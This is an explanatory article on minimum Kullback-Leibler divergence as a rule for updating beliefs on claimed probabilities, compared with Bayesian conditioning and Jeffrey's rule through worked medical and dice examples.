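# Minimum Kullback-Leibler Divergence as a Rule for Updating on Claimed Distributions, Compared with Bayesian Conditioning

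## Background: prior beliefs, conditioning and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Minimum-divergence updating is a rule for revising probabilities when the new information is a statement about probabilities. A person who hears that the correct distribution lies in some set adopts the member of that set closest to their current distribution, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Some writers regard the rule as the natural extension of Bayesian conditioning to a wider class of information, while others think it conflicts with conditioning.

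*Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) uses a medical example in which a treatment can bring a patient no improvement, partial improvement or complete improvement. The receiver, the person who updates, starts with probabilities for these three states, say 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A source, here an AI-assisted clinical assessment, then reports that 80% of similar patients had partial or complete improvement. The receiver takes this to mean that the last two states together have probability 80%, rather than the 50% initially assigned. The report excludes none of the three states, and no set of them corresponds to the statement "the probability is 80%", so Bayes' rule over these states does not determine how the receiver should update.

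### Distributions, events and two rules for changing them

A distribution gives each state a non-negative number, and the numbers add up to 1. The receiver's distribution before the claim is the prior, μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the distribution afterwards is the posterior, q. An event is a set of states, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its states. "The patient improves" is the event E that contains partial and complete improvement, and μ(E) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

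Bayesian conditioning applies when the receiver learns that an event E has occurred. States outside E get probability zero, and each state s inside E gets q(s) = μ(s)/μ(E). If a doctor who has examined the patient says that the patient is improving, the posterior is (0, 0.6, 0.4). Partial improvement is still one and a half times as likely as complete improvement, as it was before the news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides this kind of learning into two stages. The probability of the evidence first jumps to 1, without any inference, and the receiver then works out the consequences for everything else. The 80% report does not fit the first stage, because the probability of E should become 0.8 rather than 1.

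The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for that situation. It applies when the states are divided into a partition, meaning non-overlapping cells that together cover every possibility, and the receiver has a new probability for each cell. Jeffrey's rule rescales the probabilities within each cell to add up to the cell's new total, keeping their proportions the same. In the medical case, the probability of the cell "no improvement" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 0.4, and the probability of the cell E rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6. The posterior is (0.2, 0.48, 0.32). When one cell receives probability 1, the rule is the same as ordinary conditioning on that cell.

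Keeping the proportions is a substantive assumption. *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) describes four equally suspect defendants, two of them left-handed, and evidence that puts the probability of a left-handed thief at 0.8. Jeffrey's rule gives the two left-handers 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each. That is right if the evidence bears only on handedness. If it also made one left-hander look guiltier than the other, the even split would be wrong, and the receiver cannot determine from the mathematics which case applies. Likewise, in the medical example, a receiver who suspects that most of the successes behind the 80% figure were complete recoveries has no reason to keep the old ratio of three to two.

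### Conditioning on the report itself

A Bayesian can reply that the arrival of the report is an event, even if its content is not. The receiver can enlarge the state space to include what the source might say, and condition on "the source said 80%".

This also requires the reporting process, which is the probability that the source would make each possible claim in each state of the world. Economists call it the data-generating process. Suppose the source would issue this particular report with probability 0.2 if the patient will not improve, 0.6 if the improvement will be partial and 0.9 if it will be complete. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18, which add up to 0.46, and dividing by that total gives a posterior of about (0.217, 0.391, 0.391). The probability of improvement is now about 78%, not 80%, and partial and complete improvement are equally likely. Other reporting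 probabilities would generally give a different posterior. The calculation uses the figure "80%" only to identify which report the source issued.

Dominiak and colleagues formalize this freedom in a theorem. Suppose that when a receiver learns an event occurred, an updating rule never lowers the probability of a state inside the event and always lowers the probability of a state outside it. Then the rule coincides with Bayesian conditioning for some choice of reporting process. The advice to condition on the message therefore gives almost no guidance to a receiver who knows nothing about the process. Dominiak and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect a patient to list every report an opaque system might produce, with its probability in each state. Much of the dispute between the two camps is about whether such ignorance excuses the receiver from making a rough guess.

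The difficulty is older than AI-assisted assessments. Diaconis and Zabell describe someone with probabilities for the eight possible outcomes of three future operations, who hears from a colleague that another hospital has done the operation 100 times with 80 successes. They go through four responses:

- The person can reassess everything from scratch.
- The person can try to forget the news, work out what probabilities would have seemed right beforehand on a larger space, and then condition. Diaconis and Zabell point out that this is psychologically very hard and in principle no less work than starting again.
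- The person can treat the three future operations and the 100 past ones as interchangeable trials and do a standard Bayesian calculation, which is doubtful if the two hospitals see different patients.
- The person can use Jeffrey's rule, with one cell for each possible number of successes, on the ground that the news says nothing about the order in which successes will come.

Even under the last option, the colleague's figure does not determine the probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes, so the person has to supply them by judgment.

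### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Jeffrey's rule requires a new probability for every cell of a partition, and many claims do not provide this. For example, "Partial improvement is at least as likely as none" compares two probabilities without giving either. To handle such claims, the receiver needs some measure of how far each permitted distribution lies from the prior.

For two distributions a and b over the same states, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

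D(a||b) = Σ a(s) ln( a(s)/b(s) ),

where the sum runs over the states s and ln is the natural logarithm. The ratio a(s)/b(s) shows how many times likelier the state is under a than under b. Its logarithm is positive where a is larger and negative where b is larger, and the formula averages these logarithms with a supplying the weights. If observations really come from a, D(a||b) is the average strength of the evidence that one observation gives for a against b.

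Take the posterior from Jeffrey's rule, q = (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), and the prior μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With the logarithms averaged under q,

D(q||μ) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.48 ln(0.48/0.3) + 0.32 ln(0.32/0.2)
= −0.183 + 0.226 + 0.150 = 0.193.

With the two distributions swapped,

D(μ||q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.48) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.32)
= 0.458 − 0.141 − 0.094 = 0.223.

The logarithms in the second calculation are those of the first with their signs reversed, but the weights and totals are different. *Learning from What's Right and Learning from What's Wrong* (2021) notes that the quantity is called a divergence rather than a distance because of this asymmetry.

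Individual terms of D(a||b) can be negative, but their sum cannot, and it is zero only when a and b are identical. This follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Substituting x = b(s)/a(s) and averaging under a shows that −D(a||b) is at most the sum of b(s) − a(s) over the states where a(s) > 0. That sum is at most zero because, over those states, a sums to 1 and b sums to at most 1.

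A state with a(s) = 0 adds nothing to D(a||b), but a state with b(s) = 0 and a(s) > 0 makes it infinite. For the conditioned posterior q = (0, 0.6, 0.4), D(q||μ) is ln 2, about 0.693, while D(μ||q) is infinite because q assigns zero probability to "no improvement", which had positive probability under the prior μ.

### The minimum-divergence rule and its two directions

Write I for the claim set, the set of distributions that are consistent with what the source said. The minimum-divergence rule tells the receiver to adopt the member of I with the smallest divergence from the prior. If the prior already belongs to I, the smallest value is zero and the receiver stays put. Otherwise the rule comes in two versions:

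- Minimize D(q||μ), the posterior-weighted divergence, with logarithms averaged under the candidate posterior.
- Minimize D(μ||q), the prior-weighted divergence, with logarithms averaged under the prior.

The claim "80%" allows every distribution that gives no improvement 0.2 and splits the other 0.8 somehow. Four of them compare as follows.

| Candidate posterior | Posterior-weighted divergence | Prior-weighted divergence |
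|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.48, 0.32) | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| (0.20, 0.45, 0.35) | 0.195 | 0.225 |
| (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 0.209 | 0.233 |
| (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.233 | 0.250 |

Both directions of the divergence are smaller for the first row, which is the answer from Jeffrey's rule, than for any other permitted split. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) proves this for the posterior-weighted version, and Dominiak and colleagues prove it for the f-divergences, a family that includes both directions. The result depends on the measure, though, and straight-line distance is smallest for the second row, because that row adds the same 0.15 to partial and complete improvement regardless of which was likelier to begin with.

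The two directions can also disagree. Suppose the source says only that partial improvement is at least as likely as none. The prior-weighted version gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which leaves the probability of complete improvement unchanged. The posterior-weighted version gives roughly (0.397, 0.397, 0.205), which raises that probability slightly even though the source said nothing about complete improvement. The difference is tiny in this example, but not for some other claims.

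Terminology varies across the literature. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call the posterior-weighted rule "infomin" and the quantity it minimizes "KL divergence", and they write the prior first inside the brackets. The 2025 paper on Lockean beliefs uses the same name for the same quantity but writes the posterior first. Zhao (2022), in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, uses "K-L divergence" for the prior-weighted divergence. Dominiak and colleagues do the same and call the posterior-weighted one "reverse KL", so their "reverse KL" is what Gaifman and Vasudevan call "KL divergence". Some philosophers call the prior-weighted form "inverse" KL. The meaning of "forward" also varies, because it depends on which distribution an author treats as the starting point.

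Part of the confusion about the order of the arguments comes from a related task, approximation. According to *Optimal Belief Approximation* (2016), replacing a complicated distribution with a simpler one requires varying the second argument of the divergence, while updating on a constraint requires varying the first. The reliable way to tell which argument is which is to check which distribution multiplies the logarithm.

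### Where the rule came from

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the divergence in 1951. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*, they were concerned with discrimination, the statistical problem of telling two populations apart. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only certain averages should adopt, among the distributions that fit them, the one with the greatest entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is). If the prior is uniform over n states, D(q||μ) equals ln n minus the entropy of q, so Jaynes's principle is the posterior-weighted rule for that prior. Later authors allowed any prior. Zhao credits the earliest version of the general principle to a 1959 book by Kullback, who recommended the posterior that is hardest to discriminate from the prior.

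Jeffrey, a philosopher, introduced his rule in 1957 and developed it in a 1965 book, although the Oxford astronomer Donkin had partly anticipated it in 1851. Jeffrey doubted that observation often makes any statement certain. Diaconis and Zabell give the example of a radio listener who knows that the person reading Shakespeare is either Olivier or Gielgud, and after a few lines thinks it is probably Olivier. The listener has recognized a voice but could not list the features to condition on. In 1980 P. M. Williams connected the two lines of work by showing that conditioning and Jeffrey's rule are both special cases of minimizing the posterior-weighted divergence. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had already objected in 1971 that Jaynes's principle clashes with ordinary conditioning once the receiver assigns probabilities to the constraints that might turn up.

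Economists have since returned to the question. Their standard model gives every agent a joint prior over states and signals. Zhao drops that assumption for an agent who hears statements of the form "A is at least as likely as B". One example is a woman who believes a new virus is less contagious than SARS and then sees her neighbor, a respected doctor, taking SARS-era precautions. Zhao derives the prior-weighted rule from four requirements on how such an agent revises beliefs. One requires the agent to move just enough probability to make the two events equally likely. Dominiak and colleagues extend the range of claims to probability intervals, exact distributions and finite lists of rival models. They let the agent choose the distance, so two people who have the same prior, hear the same claim and follow Bayes' rule whenever it applies can still reach different posteriors.

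## Turning a claim into a set of allowed distributions

Before minimizing the divergence, the receiver has to translate the source's words into a condition on the posterior q. In the medical example, the patient's prior over no, partial and complete improvement (n, p and c in the table) is μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Kind of claim | Example | Condition on q | Convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | "The patient is improving" | q(p) + q(c) = 1 | yes |
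| An event has probability β | "The chance of improvement is 80%" | q(p) + q(c) = 0.8 | yes |
| A probability lies in an interval | "It is between 60% and 70%" | 0.6 ≤ q(p) + q(c) ≤ 0.7 | yes |
| A is at least γ times as likely as B | "Complete improvement is at least twice as likely as partial" | q(c) ≥ 2q(p) | yes |
| A conditional probability | "If there is improvement, the chance that it is complete is 70%" | q(c) = 0.7(q(p) + q(c)) | yes |
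| An expected value | "The expected gain is 5 points", where partial improvement is worth 4 and complete improvement 10 | 4q(p) + 10q(c) = 5 | yes |
| One exact distribution | "The chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3" | q = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | yes |
| A finite list | "They are either those or 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2" | q is one of the two | no |

These forms overlap. An event claim is a probability claim with β = 1, and Zhao also gets it from a comparison: if the empty event is at least as likely as the complement of E, the complement must have probability zero. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, the expected value is the most general form, because claims about events, odds and conditional probabilities all reduce to it. For an event, take a quantity that equals 1 inside the event and 0 outside. The conditional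 probability in the table needs a small trick. Let the quantity be 1 for complete improvement, 0 for partial improvement and 0.7 for none. Its expected value, q(c) + 0.7q(n), equals 0.7 exactly when the condition in the table holds. (The condition also admits q = (1, 0, 0), where improvement is impossible and the conditional probability has no value.)

Some claims are too vague to define a set of allowed distributions. In "The chance of improvement is probably above 60%", the word "probably" leaves it unclear which distributions the source rules out.

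The first six conditions are linear, so each allows a convex set of distributions. If two distributions satisfy a linear equation or inequality, so does every mixture of them. For example, if q1 and q2 both give improvement a probability of 0.8, so does any weighted average of the two. Adding more linear conditions keeps the set convex, and Kyburg (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, notes that comparisons, marginal probabilities and bounds usually produce a polytope, a convex set with flat faces. A set containing a single distribution is also convex, but a set containing only two is not, because it leaves out their average.

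Independence is a less obvious exception. Suppose a source says only that two coin tosses are independent. One permitted distribution gives each coin a 1/3 chance of heads, and another gives each coin 2/3. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, average these two and get 5/18 for two heads, 5/18 for two tails and 4/18 for each mixed outcome. In the average, each coin has a 1/2 chance of heads, so independence would require 1/4 for every outcome. The average is therefore outside the permitted set.

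### Why convexity matters

Suppose the source says that the chance of improvement is either at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. The prior puts it at 0.5. The closest distribution in the lower range is (0.8, 0.12, 0.08) and the closest in the upper range is (0.2, 0.48, 0.32). Both have a posterior-weighted divergence of 0.193 from the prior and a prior-weighted divergence of 0.223, so the rule gives the receiver no way to choose between the pessimistic answer and the optimistic one. Averaging the two gives the prior, which the claim rules out.

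Such a tie cannot occur in a convex set. When the prior gives every state a positive probability, both directions of the KL divergence are strictly convex in q. So if two different distributions have the same finite divergence from the prior, their midpoint is strictly closer to the prior than either of them. A convex set that contains both distributions also contains their midpoint, so neither of the two is the closest.

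That argument shows there is at most one closest member. For one to exist, *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) requires the set to be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. "More than 80%" fails this test because 0.801 is closer to the prior than 0.81, 0.8001 is closer still, and so on without end. Reading the claim as "at least 80%" solves the problem and makes no practical difference. *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (2026) gives a third condition, from the information theorist Imre Csiszár, that some member must have a finite divergence from the prior. With the posterior-weighted divergence, this condition fails if the source claims a positive probability for a state with zero prior probability, and with the prior-weighted divergence, it fails for any event claim that excludes a state with positive prior probability.

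A non-convex set can still have a single closest member. In the last example, a receiver who started at 0.6 would move to 0.8. Dominiak and colleagues nonetheless admit only sets that are closed and either convex or finite, which excludes claims that join separate ranges. For finite sets, they add a fixed ranking to break ties between equally close members.

### States the claim does not mention

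The receiver must also decide how finely to describe the states. Van Fraassen uses the coarsest relevant partition, which groups all the states that the claim does not distinguish between. When the claim gives an expected value, each group, or cell, contains the states in which the quantity takes the same value. For the 80% claim, the partition has only two cells, improvement and no improvement.

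This simplification is safe because the divergence splits into two parts. Let A run over the cells, and let q_A and μ_A be the posterior and prior conditional on A. Then

D(q||μ) = Σ q(A) ln( q(A)/μ(A) ) + Σ q(A) D(q_A||μ_A).

The claim restricts only the cell totals, which fix the first sum. The second sum is never negative, and it is zero when the receiver keeps the prior's proportions inside every cell. So the receiver can find the best cell totals first and then divide each total in the prior's proportions. For the 80% claim, the first sum is 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6 ≈ 0.193, which is the whole divergence from the prior of the posterior given by Jeffrey's rule. The prior-weighted divergence splits in the same way, with μ(A) as the weight in both sums.

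Splitting a state further therefore does not change its total updated probability. If the receiver divides complete improvement into fast recovery (0.05) and slow recovery (0.15), updating on the 80% claim multiplies both by 1.6, and they still add up to 0.32. Minimizing straight-line distance instead gives partial and complete improvement 0.45 and 0.35 before the split. After the split, it adds 0.1 to each of the three improvement states, so partial and complete improvement both end up at 0.4. Under this rule, the probability of complete improvement depends on how many kinds of recovery the receiver lists.

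In Zhao's example of a comparative claim, someone who thinks a die is fair hears that a 1 is at least as likely as 3, 4 and 5 together. The cells are {1}, {3, 4, 5} and {2, 6}. The prior-weighted rule gives each cell a probability of 1/3, so 3, 4 and 5 get 1/9 each, while 2 and 6 stay at 1/6 each.

### One sentence, several sets

Deciding what the source meant is a large part of the receiver's task, and it comes before any of this mathematics. Dominiak and colleagues quote an assessment that puts a patient's risk at "9% or 17%, depending on a risk factor", with figures from the Mayo Clinic's heart disease calculator. Suppose the patient's own estimate was 12%.

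If the claim set contains only 9% and 17%, the patient's estimate moves from 12% to 9%, which is closer than 17% in both directions of the divergence. If the set is the interval from 9% to 17%, the estimate stays at 12%. The set could also contain the averages w × 17% + (1 − w) × 9%, where w is the unknown probability that the patient has the risk factor. With only two states, disease and no disease, these averages fill the same interval. They are more restrictive than the interval when the states distinguish mild from severe disease. For example, if the calculator gives 7% mild and 2% severe disease without the factor, and 9% mild and 8% severe with it, a total risk of 13% has to consist of 8% mild and 5% severe disease. The interval would also allow 13% mild and no severe disease. A patient who knows that a quarter of similar people have the factor can calculate a single figure, 11%.

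The list seems the worst of these readings for a patient who has not been tested for the factor. Adopting 9% amounts to being sure the factor is absent, and nothing in the assessment supports that.

Dominiak and colleagues consider a related problem in which the receiver knows that a message came from some blend of two reporting processes but doesn't know the proportions. They allow every weighted average of the two Bayesian posteriors. The average closest to the prior is itself the Bayesian posterior for some blend, so selecting it in effect fixes the unknown proportions.

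Data raise a similar difficulty. "80% of similar patients improved" describes a sample, and the receiver has to turn it into a condition on one patient's probabilities. Uffink (1996) notes in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that people usually set the expected value equal to the observed average, but that other rules are available. If the figure came from 100 patients, a range around 80% would be at least as natural as exactly 80%. Uffink considers the choice of rule crucial to whether entropy methods conflict with Bayesian conditioning at all. That seems right, since a conflict may come from how the data were turned into a condition rather than from the updating.

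"If" sentences are ambiguous in another way. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, use the example "if you smoke, you'll get lung cancer". This warning raises the receiver's probability of cancer given smoking to some value below 1, since hardly anyone takes it to mean that every smoker gets cancer. The claim set is then the one for a conditional probability, as in van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, the best-known case. On a strict reading, "if A, then B" makes the conditional probability exactly 1. Then "A and not B" has probability zero, so the receiver has learned an event and can condition on it. Conditioning makes A less likely, because it rules out some of the ways A could be true.

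That last effect can look wrong. In an example that Eva and colleagues take from Douven and Romeijn, Sarah and her sister Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel. Marian finds out that a wedding party has booked the inside area in case of rain, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they cannot have their drinks there. Suppose Sarah gave rain a probability of 0.3, and drinks a probability of 0.9 if it rained. If she excludes only "rain and drinks", her probability of rain falls to 0.03/0.73, about 4%, which is absurd. Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns that something will keep them from sitting inside if it rains, and that she regards this as independent of the weather. Conditioning on both facts leaves her probability of rain at 0.3. On their account, the absurd result came from leaving out part of what Sarah learned, not from the updating rule.

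### Accepting the claim

Using a claim set as a hard limit means trusting the source completely. Dominiak and colleagues break this trust into two axioms. Compliance covers exact claims: a receiver who hears that π is the true distribution adopts π whole, and values a bet on any event E at the probability π(E). Internal Consistency covers the rest. For every claim, the set must contain one distribution such that the receiver behaves as if the source had stated exactly that distribution. Together, the axioms put the posterior inside the claim set. (They weaken Compliance for a source that is only partly trusted.)

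The two axioms do not connect the posterior to the prior. A receiver could satisfy both by always picking the most evenly spread distribution in the set. Minimizing a divergence between posterior and prior connects them, and also implies that the posterior equals the prior if the prior already fits the claim. Zhao makes this a separate axiom, called Stationarity. The reasoning is that someone with no beliefs about which statements might arrive can treat a statement that already fits the prior only as confirmation.

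A Bayesian can become more confident on learning that someone else agrees. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who watch a horse race and separately become 80% confident that horse A won. If each thinks the other is more likely to report 80% when A won than when A lost, both should end up above 80% after comparing notes. Easwaran and colleagues propose a shortcut called Upco, which multiplies the two people's odds. Confidence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so the result is 16 to 1, or about 94%. Upco matches conditioning if the probability that the other person reports q is proportional to q when A won and to 1 − q when A lost. For opinions about objective chances, according to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

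Fully accepting a claim can move the receiver's confidence in the wrong direction. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently arrives at 96%. If the doctor accepts the colleague's figure as an exact claim, the doctor's confidence falls to 96%, but both Christensen and Easwaran's group think it should rise.

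The doctor does not have to take "I am 96% confident" that way, though. It describes the colleague's state of mind, while Compliance is about the claim that the correct probability is 96%. If the colleague had already taken the doctor's evidence into account, the doctor could reasonably adopt the 96% figure. If the two have separate evidence, {0.96} is the wrong claim set. Stationarity is harder to defend for a receiver who has even a rough idea that the source is right more often than wrong, because that is enough to make agreement informative.

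People follow Stationarity more closely than one might expect. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 participants photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers. Taken literally, "More likely Over 21" allows every probability from 0.5 to 1. After this message, participants who had already answered at least 0.9 changed their answers by an average of only 0.008. For priors above about 0.62, the average change was indistinguishable from zero.

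The experimenters told half the participants that the assistant said "over" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and "under" for about 70% of those who were not. A Bayesian who used these rates, and treated the assistant's errors as independent of their own, would raise their probability that a person was over 21 from 0.7 to about 0.87 on hearing "over". The informed participants updated much like the uninformed ones.

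Kovach and colleagues also estimated how participants understood the messages, using a model in which people move only part of the way toward the claim set. In the best fit, participants took "More likely Over 21" to mean a probability of at least 0.68, a narrower set than the literal one. These estimates are averages, and only 46.7% of participants individually passed the test for a threshold beyond which they stopped updating. Participants left 78.6% of their answers unchanged, and 32 participants never changed one, which may partly reflect reluctance to move a slider. But the unchanged answers were concentrated where the prior already fitted the message, which reluctance alone would not explain.

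## Choosing the direction of the divergence

If a source gives the probability of an event, or a range for it, both directions of the KL divergence lead to the same posterior. The simplest claims on which the two directions differ are comparisons between events. In Zhao's example of the fair die, the source says that a 1 is at least as likely as 3, 4 and 5 together. For faces 1 to 6, the prior-weighted rule gives (1/3, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9, 1/6), while the posterior-weighted rule gives about (0.317, 0.183, 0.106, 0.106, 0.106, 0.183). Both rules make a 1 as likely as 3, 4 and 5 together, but the posterior-weighted rule also raises the probabilities of 2 and 6 from 0.167 to 0.183, although the source said nothing about them.

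The "Kullback-Leibler minimization" that Zhao defends is therefore the prior-weighted rule. Zhao points out that John Shore and Rodney Johnson used the other direction in their 1980 paper, which is the standard axiomatic defense of minimizing KL divergence.

To see where the numbers come from, group the faces into three cells with prior probabilities a = 1/6 for {1}, b = 1/2 for {3, 4, 5} and c = 1/3 for {2, 6}. The closest posterior gives the first two cells the same probability x and leaves 1 − 2x for the third. The posterior-weighted divergence is then

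x ln(x/a) + x ln(x/b) + (1 − 2x) ln((1 − 2x)/c),

and setting its derivative to zero gives x/(1 − 2x) = √(ab)/c. The same steps with the prior-weighted divergence give x/(1 − 2x) = ((a + b)/2)/c. So the receiver replaces both a and b with their mean, leaves c alone, and rescales everything to add up to 1. The prior-weighted rule uses the arithmetic mean, 1/3, and no rescaling is necessary. The posterior-weighted rule uses the geometric mean, 0.289. The total is then only 0.911, and dividing by it pushes up 2 and 6. Since the geometric mean of two different numbers is always below the arithmetic mean, the posterior-weighted rule always raises the states outside the comparison when the comparison contradicts the prior.

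### What each direction measures

Suppose someone draws n times from μ. The probability that every state s turns up exactly nq(s) times is

n! / Π (nq(s))! × Π μ(s)^(nq(s)),

where Π stands for a product over the states. For large n, ln n! is close to n ln n − n. With that approximation, the logarithm of the whole expression is about −n D(q||μ). The posterior-weighted divergence is therefore the rate at which it becomes improbable that a sample from the prior shows the frequencies q. Swapping the two distributions, D(μ||q) is the rate at which it becomes improbable that a sample from q shows the frequencies μ.

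In 1,000 rolls of a fair die, 1 is very unlikely to come up as often as 3, 4 and 5 together. If it does, the posterior-weighted frequencies are about ten times as probable as the prior-weighted ones. The posterior-weighted frequencies of 2 and 6 rise because every sequence of rolls of a fair die is equally probable, and more sequences have these frequencies than the prior-weighted ones.

If a biased die satisfies the claim, but all six faces were almost equally common in a record of 1,000 past rolls, the prior-weighted answer makes this record about ten times as probable as the posterior-weighted answer does. Zhao connects this case to a 1966 result by Robert Berk. If a Bayesian is certain that the true distribution lies in the claim set, but keeps receiving data that come from μ, then under certain regularity conditions the Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the member q of the set that minimizes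 D(μ||q).

A receiver who hears one trusted statement has neither an improbable sample nor an endless stream of data, but these two cases still help somewhat in choosing a rule. If the prior summarizes a long record of similar patients and the claim corrects it, the receiver wants the permitted distribution that best fits the record, which favors the prior-weighted rule. If the prior describes a known mechanism and the claim reports the distribution of outcomes in one batch, the posterior-weighted rule is more suitable.

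The directions also differ in which beliefs they use to evaluate the change. D(μ||q) averages ln(μ(s)/q(s)) under the prior, so it is the loss the receiver expects, by current beliefs, from adopting q, when beliefs are scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to the true state. D(q||μ) is the corresponding gain, judged by the new beliefs. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives the logarithm from requirements on "information gain". For example, the gain from one probability to another must not depend on the path between them, and it must stay the same if both probabilities are multiplied by the same number. Toda then has the receiver minimize the average gain under the posterior, but this choice of weights is separate from the derivation of the logarithm. With prior weights, the average gain would be −D(μ||q), and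 minimizing it would move the receiver as far from the prior as possible, so a defender of the prior-weighted rule has to frame it in terms of losses instead.

When the prior is uniform, the posterior-weighted rule maximizes entropy and the prior-weighted rule maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the posterior probabilities. In *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues treat these as special cases that arise from the asymmetry of the divergence.

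### States with probability zero

Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, explains the asymmetry by combining several distributions into one. The distribution p that minimizes the weighted sum of D(q_i||p) is the ordinary average of the q_i. The one that minimizes the weighted sum of D(p||q_i) is their geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1. Take (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), with equal weights. The ordinary average is (0.25, 0.45, 0.3), but the geometric average is (0, 0.6, 0.4), because a zero in either distribution acts as a veto. Ortega therefore associates the ordinary average with "or" and the geometric one with "and". (Ortega also derives Bayes' rule from the second formula with weights of 1 and 1. The formula as stated needs weights that add up to 1, though, and with 1 and 1 the minimizer is proportional to the square root of prior times likelihood.)

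The same veto applies in updating, because under the posterior-weighted rule a state with prior probability zero stays at zero, whatever the source says. Suppose a receiver with the prior (0.5, 0.5, 0) considers complete improvement impossible and is told that its probability is 20%. Every posterior that fits this claim has an infinite posterior-weighted divergence, so the rule gives no answer. The receiver has to reject the claim or admit that the prior was wrong.

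The prior-weighted divergence allows the posterior to give positive probability to a state the prior excluded, because a state with μ(s) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. In this example its minimum is at (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), where it equals −ln 0.8, or 0.223. But if the receiver had excluded two kinds of complete improvement, every way of dividing the 0.2 between them would give the same divergence. Zhao avoids this problem by considering only posteriors that give zero probability to whatever the prior excluded, and by having the agent ignore claims that no such posterior satisfies. An agent who wants to give an excluded event positive probability needs a further axiom that determines how to divide that probability within the event.

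Zeros in the posterior are a problem for the prior-weighted rule, and a more awkward one because ordinary conditioning creates them. If the patient is certainly improving, the prior-weighted divergence is infinite for every permitted posterior. One remedy is to take a limit. If improvement is claimed to have probability β, the minimizer is (1 − β, 0.6β, 0.4β). As β approaches 1, the divergence grows without bound, but the minimizer approaches (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is the Bayesian answer.

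Dominiak and colleagues instead modify the divergence. They leave out the terms for states with posterior probability zero, map the remaining sum into the range between 0 and 1, and subtract the number of states that still have positive probability. A posterior that gives positive probability to more states therefore always counts as closer to the prior, and the sum decides between posteriors with equally many such states. For the improving patient, this again gives (0, 0.6, 0.4). The modification has a drawback when a source offers a list of distributions. A candidate that matches the prior almost perfectly but gives zero to some very unlikely state ranks below any candidate without zeros, however poorly that candidate matches the prior otherwise. The posterior-weighted rule needs no modification in either case, which makes it more convenient for a receiver who expects to hear that events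 have occurred.

### Why Jeffrey's rule does not settle the direction

One might hope to choose a direction by asking which one extends Bayesian updating correctly. Both do, and so do infinitely many other measures. An f-divergence has the form

Σ μ(s) φ( q(s)/μ(s) ),

where φ is a strictly convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(x) = −ln x gives the prior-weighted KL divergence, and φ(x) = x ln x gives the posterior-weighted one. Another choice is φ(x) = (x − 1)², which gives the chi-squared divergence, the sum of (q(s) − μ(s))²/μ(s).

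All of these divergences agree with Jeffrey's rule because φ is strictly convex in each of them. Suppose the source fixes the probability of E at β. However the receiver divides β among the states in E, the average of the ratios q(s)/μ(s), weighted by the prior within E, is β/μ(E). By strict convexity, the average of φ over these ratios is smallest when the ratios are all equal, so the receiver multiplies the prior probability of every state in E by the same factor. The same argument applies to the states outside E.

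Dominiak and colleagues also prove a partial converse for distances that are a sum of one differentiable, strictly convex term per state, with at least three states. They require that learning the probability of E never changes the receiver's preference between two bets that differ only inside E. This condition, called Informational Dynamic Consistency, is equivalent to following Jeffrey's rule for such claims. It implies that the distance is an f-divergence because, at the closest posterior, the terms for the states in E must all have the same slope. If the slopes are equal whenever the ratios q(s)/μ(s) are equal, the slope can depend only on the ratio.

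Because the theorem uses a single prior, it covers only posteriors that don't put too much probability on any one outcome. For the medical prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it covers posteriors that assign at most 0.71 to no improvement, 0.60 to partial improvement and 0.50 to complete improvement. These limits disappear if the receiver follows Jeffrey's rule from every prior.

Interval claims don't distinguish the divergences either. If the source puts an event's probability between two bounds and the prior probability is outside them, minimizing any f-divergence moves the probability to the nearer bound and keeps the relative probabilities within the event and within its complement. A claim that compares probabilities does distinguish the divergences, as the die example shows.

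| Divergence | Mean that replaces a and b | Posterior for 1 | Posterior for 3, 4 and 5, each | Posterior for 2 and 6, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-weighted KL | arithmetic, 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Posterior-weighted KL | geometric, 0.289 | 0.317 | 0.106 | 0.183 |
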